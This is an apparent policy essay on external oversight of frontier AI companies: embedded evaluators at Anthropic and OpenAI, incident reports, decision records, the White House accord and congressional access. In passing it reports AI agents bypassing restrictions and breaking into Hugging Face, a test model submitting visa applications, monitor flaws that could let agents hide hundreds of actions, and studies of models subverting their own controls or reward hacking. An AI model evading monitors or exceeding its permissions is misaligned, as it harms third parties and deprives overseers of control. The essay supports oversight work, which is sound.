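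Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing simplified or relative figures for computing power instead of exact amounts, and keeping the figures confidential if even those would intensify a race between companies. That should work if the regulator keeps the confidential figures secret, though a rounded number could still reveal a large shift. There is less reason to hide how many changes human experts review, because competitors could make little use of that number.

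For a company this size, the easiest objection to answer is that compliance would be too burdensome. The two tests that Charnock and colleagues name, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, take considerable computing power and are hard to run reliably. They are also becoming less informative as the best models approach the top scores. But large developers already run such tests when they release models. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. They do not estimate how much staff or money compliance would require.

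Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose making reports longer when the risk has grown and shorter when little has changed. Some quarterly reports could then mostly confirm the previous safety case. This would save work, but frequent updates might still encourage companies to rush, and companies would still judge for themselves how much had changed.

Having to publish bad results, or facing a lawsuit like California's, could also discourage companies from looking for them. Confidential reports reduce this temptation, and so does asking companies how thoroughly they tested their safeguards as well as what they found. Companies might also point to a competitor's weaker rules to justify their own.

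Charnock and colleagues accept that none of these replies solves the problem of verification. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use a written report as evidence if a claim in it turns out to be false. This seems too optimistic, because a company that has a valuable secret model and faces a small maximum penalty may have a strong incentive to understate what the model can do, especially if nobody else can test it.

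### Decisions the reports could still miss

Suppose that after the discovery on 12 April, Larch's safety team asked management to stop using the model for a month, and management refused because a competitor was close behind. Outside oversight exists to question decisions like this. A regulator with full answers to the 15 questions would know which behaviour the company watched for and how it had planned to respond. If the company had planned to suspend a model that hid its activity, and someone also reported the incident, the regulator could see that the company hadn't followed its plan.

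The answers might not show who made the decision, what evidence they had or whether the safety team had objected. The question about access covers the seniority and approximate number of employees who can use a model, which would help reveal exclusive access. But it doesn't cover whether an executive has a version without monitoring, or whether government officials can use the model. Charnock and colleagues recognise that information on access helps outsiders assess how concentrated control is, but leave it out of their four priorities.

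A company could record these decisions without revealing how it built Larch. For each major internal model, it could write a page listing who approved the model's use, when, on what evidence, with what exceptions, and whether safety staff disagreed. It could identify people by position instead of name. Some staff might write less candidly if they knew a regulator would read their objections, though others might be glad to have someone outside the company see them.

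This would reveal leadership decisions more directly than another set of test scores. New York's office could consider requiring such a page under its existing power to make rules. California would probably need to change its law, because SB 53 gives the emergency office no comparable power over what the summaries contain.

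## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

California's AI law doesn't require a company to let outsiders examine the models it uses in-house, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to give outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. He made the promise on 12 September 2026 in an essay urging the industry to slow down, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, using the phrase "employee-like access".

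An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to some or most of what the company's own safety staff can see. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November. Both companies linked their programmes to the audit promise in the White House accord, which they had signed in September.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

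Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it accountable for its decisions, but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a compromise in which evaluators see the sensitive material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has this access and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. The top level adds employee-like access, and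 so far only METR has it.

Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and much the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's post. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

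The ban on discussing architecture could prove important. Safety researchers at OpenAI, including some it later dismissed, had worried about new designs in which models write down less of their reasoning. An evaluator who can't study a model's design has to guess from its output how much reasoning is missing. But Anthropic has an obvious motive for the ban, because competitors would want to copy the design.

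METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company cannot veto them. But Anthropic can redact specified kinds of information from METR's reports. These categories are supposed to be narrow and agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

METR may have had to bargain for this. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

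### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each of its assessors a different job. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them, will put six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. The team will check four claims:

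- Training did not give models an incentive to do this.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- People could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

To check them, Apollo will get selected released and unreleased models, model copies saved during training, training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Apollo can look only at the models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

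METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring system. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its programme would be narrower than METR's proposal.

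In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce says it will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Its staff will be able to read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can ask for more access during the review and will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

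Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it adds little outside oversight if the results go mainly to OpenAI.

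### What employees may say and what assessors may publish

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If an employee wanted to warn Apollo about a manager, the company would therefore hear about it first.

Apollo also needs support for anything an employee tells it before it can publish the claim. Suppose an approved engineer says that managers switched off a monitor for a weekend to finish a training run on time. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitoring records, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

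This rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. It works reasonably well for facts recorded in a log, but badly for a decision that two executives made in conversation, since the company may be the only one able to confirm what the employee said.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its two public reports, but Apollo says OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Some evidence may be both confidential and unfavourable. A log of a safeguard failing, for example, may also reveal how the safeguard works, which could give OpenAI a legitimate reason to request that the log be redacted. Apollo could still tell readers that the omission had weakened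 its case.

Transluce accepted a tighter restriction, under which it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its public report will therefore cover only released models, even though people outside the company know least about the internal ones.

But Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The board will therefore have at least one report that management did not write, whereas the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had little evidence from outside the company.

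The main terms are easier to compare side by side. "Not established" marks points on which the terms are unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Amodei pledged permanent access | Four months | Not established | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 | Not established |
| Unreleased models | Much the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, but no details of architecture | Selected models and training checkpoints | Checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | At least one | "Deep access" to internal models |
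| Staff and internal messages | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague; access to messages not established | Approved staff only; no Slack | Staff contact not established; no Slack | Documents and transcripts; no Slack | Works with OpenAI's researchers; no Slack |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | Two reports; redactions; staff statements need support | Not established | Released models only; redactions; full version goes to a board committee | Some findings |
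| Funding | Donations; no fee, but free use of models | Not established | Donations; no fee | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing | Not established |
| Power to stop a decision | None announced | None announced | None announced | None, but can complain to the board committee | None announced |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might see what staff are worried about. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who has no Slack and may speak only to approved coworkers.

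Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors will investigate and often approves their team members. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but documents from the parties to the assessment support the main point. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

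OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, the company said the access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

The critics are right that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes it because no law required OpenAI to admit independent evaluators, but he still holds the company to the stronger pledge. The programme's limits would be easier to accept if OpenAI had given a date for removing them. Only Transluce has announced a plan for broader access, and it has not settled the details with OpenAI.

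OpenAI's caution is also reasonable, since people in the field often change jobs and AI companies fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address that fear more directly than banning evaluators from talking to most employees.

### Whether six people are enough

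Anthropic came closer to its promise, but six people can't look at everything a large AI company does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He has seen small teams audit large organisations and find real problems in the areas they reached, after which everyone else became too confident about the areas they hadn't.

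An earlier exercise at OpenAI partly supports his view. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August, mainly to study the company's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. Two people were enough to find serious flaws, though nobody knows how many others they missed.

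METR's six-person team could also use AI to read more, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. But METR probably relies on models from the companies it examines, since those companies provide them for free. This is awkward because the team is trying to find out whether those models are trustworthy.

Anthropic's answer to the shortage of people is to bring in more organisations. It is in early talks with several, including Hugging Face.

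### Whether the evaluators are independent

Experts told Reuters they doubt evaluators can be independent when the companies choose them. Anthropic's criteria exclude anyone who owns shares in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet these criteria. Donations fund it and it takes no fees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though companies give it free use of their models.

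METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

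METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and concern about future invitations had already affected some of its editing of the Hugging Face report. A company that can later choose a friendlier evaluator has some influence over what its current one writes, even if nobody mentions it.

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic on an arrangement to evaluate models and test how they hold up against attack. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a commercial partnership with Accenture. The two companies set up a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. Accenture makes money by helping customers adopt Claude, so it has a reason not to alarm them. Faculty might still do excellent technical work, but it shouldn't be the only organisation to check anything important.

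### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first good public example of what this kind of access can produce. It estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the speedup is due to AI. The work began before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic considers it separate from the embedded programme.

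METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is far from certain of this estimate and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

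The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to such tests.

Much of the speedup involves models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI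 in 2027* says that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who followed only Anthropic's public models would have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the overall pace has doubled, a simple calculation gives AI's effect as

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8.$$

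This is just below a factor of two, Anthropic's warning threshold. If the overall pace had risen by a factor of 2.25, the same calculation would give exactly 2. The calculation is mine and leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, but it shows how easily fair-minded people could disagree about whether the threshold had been reached.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said after reading her colleagues' findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

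METR had also read the private version of the August risk report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. I think this is the best argument so far for embedded evaluators, because no one without access to both versions could have spotted the difference.

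The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could state its broad conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That was better than the summer pilot at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed.

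Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He is probably right, but he is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Readers need the redacted evidence to judge his decision, and they have to take METR's word for it.

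### Whether evaluators can examine leaders' decisions

METR compared what Anthropic's management believed with what management told the public, so it examined a leadership decision as well as a model. METR's embedded team could examine more such decisions, because its right to publish covers the company's practices. The team could ask who approved the internal use of a new model, whether safety staff objected, and whether anyone has a version without monitoring.

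Legal privilege may limit what METR can learn. A company often consults its lawyers about its most controversial decisions, and METR can't see privileged advice. If the main discussion of a safety warning took place in emails to the legal department, the team might find only the outcome.

At OpenAI, all four assignments are about models, training and safeguards. Apollo will examine whether a model tried to subvert its controls during internal use, but its four claims don't cover whether an executive kept the model running after a warning or whether a few leaders are using it for their own purposes. An assessor might discover either by chance, but would then face the limits on talking to staff.

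These limits matter most for the danger Forethought describes, in which the model faithfully does what a small group wants. Apollo could correctly find that the model had never acted against its developers, and the danger would remain. Better tests of the model would not help, because the problem would be the people giving it instructions.

### A named person for every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues think a named person should have to take responsibility for each consequential decision about an advanced AI system. They argue that companies gradually give up control by organising themselves so that nobody can say no. They use "control" to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and will have to answer for it if they don't.

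Under their proposal, a company would write a record before acting on a decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would also include the name of any decision-maker who overrode a warning. The company would later add what happened.

An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would get a summary. Critics inside the company would have some protection, because only the supervisor would see their names. Their pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead. The company could keep technical content secret, but not the record's existence.

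Such a record might have helped when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It would have included the name of the person who approved the restart and the evidence available at the time. Someone compiling that evidence might have noticed that agents had already bypassed restrictions in May and June.

The proposal has three stages. A company could start alone by publishing who holds which powers and how many decisions changed after a challenge. Next, a contract would give the outside supervisor the power to stop a decision. Eventually, a law would make the arrangement binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only for the first stage now, and point out that it reveals little a competitor could use. They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one, to show whether checking is falling behind.

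Oversight depends heavily on which decisions a company records. The on-call staff who let a test continue in June, despite an alert, didn't think they were making a major decision, so they might not have written anything down. Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate this and would have the records include earlier decisions, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. But a large company makes thousands of those, and if it records them all, the supervisor will have too many records to read.

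People may also write their records with the evaluators in mind. An executive who fears blame could avoid approving anything that looks risky, or make a risky choice look routine. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by turning away the sickest. They would judge a decision by the evidence and reasoning at the time, not by how it turned out, which should reduce the fear of blame if employees believe they will be judged that way.

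Leaders who wanted to abuse a secret model would leave it out of the company's records, and a supervisor who read only those records could not notice the omission. The supervisor would also need to see who had used the model, how much computing power they had used, and for what, and compare that with the decisions the company had reported. An embedded team would be useful for this.

If a supervisor has the power to stop a company's decisions, somebody has to choose that supervisor. One chosen by the company might never use the power, and one chosen by the White House might use it to favour a political ally. A mistaken stop could also let a less careful competitor take the lead. These risks would be smaller if the supervisor could pause a decision for only, say, two weeks and needed approval from a court or an independent board for anything longer. Even a brief pause would have been valuable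 on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks to catch risks before they reach the public. Both groups do work on site and see confidential records as events unfold. Krell thinks the comparison reflects badly on Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners and decades of established procedure.

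The bigger difference is that American bank examiners have legal power over a bank that disagrees with them. They have a legal right to see its records and can question its staff under oath. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic refuses a request, METR can do little more than tell the public.

The public can learn more from METR about Anthropic than from a bank examiner about a bank, because examiners usually have to keep their findings confidential. But redactions hurt METR more. An examiner who has seen damning evidence can get an agency to act on it without showing it to anyone else, whereas METR has to persuade people who haven't seen it.

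Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. Federal Reserve supervisors knew about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became binding only later. AI companies may be at the same early stage. A legislature could build on what they have started without giving evaluators the full powers of a bank regulator. It could require large developers to admit evaluators they did not choose, protect employees who speak to them, and send the unredacted reports to a public agency that can order a pause. Companies could still keep their trade secrets from the public.

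## The White House accord and oversight by a few officials

METR and the other evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, and no public agency has to act on what they find. The federal government's main response has been a one-page voluntary agreement, which Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Five days later Trump announced a task force of officials to coordinate the government's work on AI.

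### What the companies promised

The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to use it, so the name covers today's systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies train their own models.

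The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text, in which each company makes four commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for these commitments.

| Commitment | Who receives the findings | Date |
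|---|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from entering technical systems in unintended ways | The board committee, from the staff who run the controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | The board committee | 31 December 2026 |
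| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who makes a similar check | The board committee | 31 December 2026 |
| Give an independent committee of the board responsibility for overseeing all this | Nobody named | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. Each company can also pick its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. A company's independent committee may also lack real independence. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who displeased him.

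The accord has no penalties. Trump calls it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether Congress or regulators might later turn the commitments into law. A company that broke a promise could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive consumers. A company would run a real risk of this if it advertised an audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it commissioned a weak one.

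The accord asks for more than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit. But the accord's auditors, like OpenAI's assessors, would examine models and safeguards but not how executives use them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super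 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that ends on 12 February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

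Michael's committee will have the most influence on what the government learns, because it is designing a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's leaders warned companies against telling the government late, fixing problems poorly or avoiding responsibility for them. She writes that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Anthropic would report such incidents to an official of the Pentagon, whose dispute with the company had gone to court that spring.

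No new rule backed the warning. Congress has not passed a law setting up the Force, and a presidential task force cannot give itself the power to demand documents. Its members can still use the powers of their own agencies, and other departments have more. The Commerce Department used an export order in June to cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The charter reportedly asks the Force to consider whether incident reports should become mandatory.

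The White House released few details at the launch, and as of 3 December it had not answered the most important questions about oversight: whether the Force may examine unreleased models, who else can read the incident reports, what the Force will do if a company refuses to cooperate, and whether Congress will see the Force's final report. None of the announced duties involves reporting to Congress.

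### Whether this adds outsiders or insiders

Kokotajlo predicted that a few company leaders and White House officials would share the secret of a powerful system. The Force partly fits that prediction, since senior officials hear from the companies and report to one man. But its existence is public, and it deals with six rival companies, so no single company controls everything the officials hear. The officials also do not answer to any company's chief executive. By the definition used so far, they count as external overseers of the companies, at least if they can get agencies to act. Nobody outside the executive branch can yet see the officials' work as well as the officials can see the companies'.

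The Force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The Key Executives lists Huang, Zuckerberg and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin among Trump's appointees to the council. Huang and Zuckerberg both signed the accord. Sacks co-chairs the council and will lead the risk study. The American Bazaar points out that earlier councils usually had more scientists and fewer people with clear political ties to the President. Huang, Zuckerberg and Brin know a great deal about AI, but they would be helping to assess risks that their own companies create.

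The Justice Department has set up its own task force, under a memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and before they seek charges or settle. Large departments need this kind of coordination so that two offices don't unknowingly pursue the same company. It also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case against a company the White House likes.

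The Force plans to consult consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and religious organisations, but nothing announced so far would let these groups see what the companies report.

### Why the administration prefers promises

Trump argues that regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports. Clayton shares the worry, saying in an interview quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) that "the risk of not being first is high." He expects rules to come from dialogue with the companies and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to chair, and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

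Voluntary rules have practical advantages too. Officials can change them quickly, which helps when nobody yet knows how best to audit an AI company. Voluntary rules may also make companies more candid. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to a system run by NASA, partly because reporting can protect them from a penalty. But that system works alongside compulsory rules and a regulator that can ground an airline. AI companies that stay quiet risk nothing comparable, only the modest state penalties and lawsuits.

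Critics see mostly reassurance in the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or publicity. OpenAI made a related point in June, when Trump ordered a voluntary government review of frontier models. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the order but wanted safety frameworks to develop through "democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026).

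A compromise would be an industry body that polices its own members. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow AI companies to form one. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations includes the idea among the priorities he sets out. Clayton knows the model from finance, where American brokers must belong to FINRA, a private regulator that can fine or expel them under rules approved by the SEC. FINRA gets this authority from a statute. Without one, an AI body would have no authority over a company that declined to join.

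### What Congress, the FTC and the courts can obtain

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported. A company does not have to answer a senator's letter. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the dismissed researchers could not have compelled him to reply either, because they were in the minority. A committee can issue a subpoena, and the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce one against a company.

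Democrats will control the congressional committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January, 40 days before the Super Intelligence Task Force's term ends. Early counts give them at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate what AI companies have been doing.

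A congressional committee will find the companies easier to question than the Force. The law that lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in court does not cover federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf, and such disputes can outlast the matter they concern. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not get his testimony until June 2021. In 2002, a judge dismissed a suit by Congress's own auditors for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A committee that wants to know what an AI company told the Force should therefore ask the company for its copy.

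An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel documents and testimony, and its confidentiality rules do not let it withhold the results from a congressional committee. By the time it finishes, it may know more about these companies than any other civilian agency. But Ferguson is the FTC's chairman and a vice chair of the Force, and Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. If the FTC closes the case quietly, the public might learn nothing.

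Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, as one may in California's case against OpenAI. But courts are slow, and the federal government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court endorsed this privilege in 1953, after the Air Force refused to give three widows its report on the plane crash that had killed their husbands. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. Even so, a later court rejected the families' claim that the government had deceived the judges.

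### How classification limits debate

American officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, so they cannot classify a company's test results just because the results are alarming. They could classify an official's assessment of those results, or the work a company does for an intelligence agency. Classifying the government's copy of an incident report would not by itself stop the company from discussing the incident, but a company with defence contracts has good reason to stay on good terms with the officials who award them.

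Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and members are not free to discuss the secrets they hear. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so, and legislators who knew about the collection could not start a public debate about it. The public found out in June, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's collection of phone records. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

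Closed briefings also exclude the people best able to notice a mistake. On 3 December the White House and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but the cryptographers who could best judge it mostly work in universities and at other companies. Publishing an unfixed weakness in widely used encryption would be reckless, but unless these cryptographers can see the discoveries, they have to trust officials and companies that both have an interest in keeping the public calm.

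### The Gang of Eight

American law already has a procedure for telling Congress about extremely sensitive decisions. The President must normally report covert actions, which are secret operations meant to influence events abroad, to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, he may instead tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the chair and senior minority member of each committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

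The rule has a sound purpose. If a few dozen legislators and their aides know about a raid, somebody may let it slip and people may die. The eight come from both parties, so the President cannot brief only his own party.

The few officials who are briefed can do little with the information. After attending a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected. The surveillance continued, and the *New York Times* revealed it more than two years later. The surveillance may not have qualified for such restricted briefings, because it was not clearly a covert action. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2006 that if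 it was not one, the full intelligence committees should have been told.

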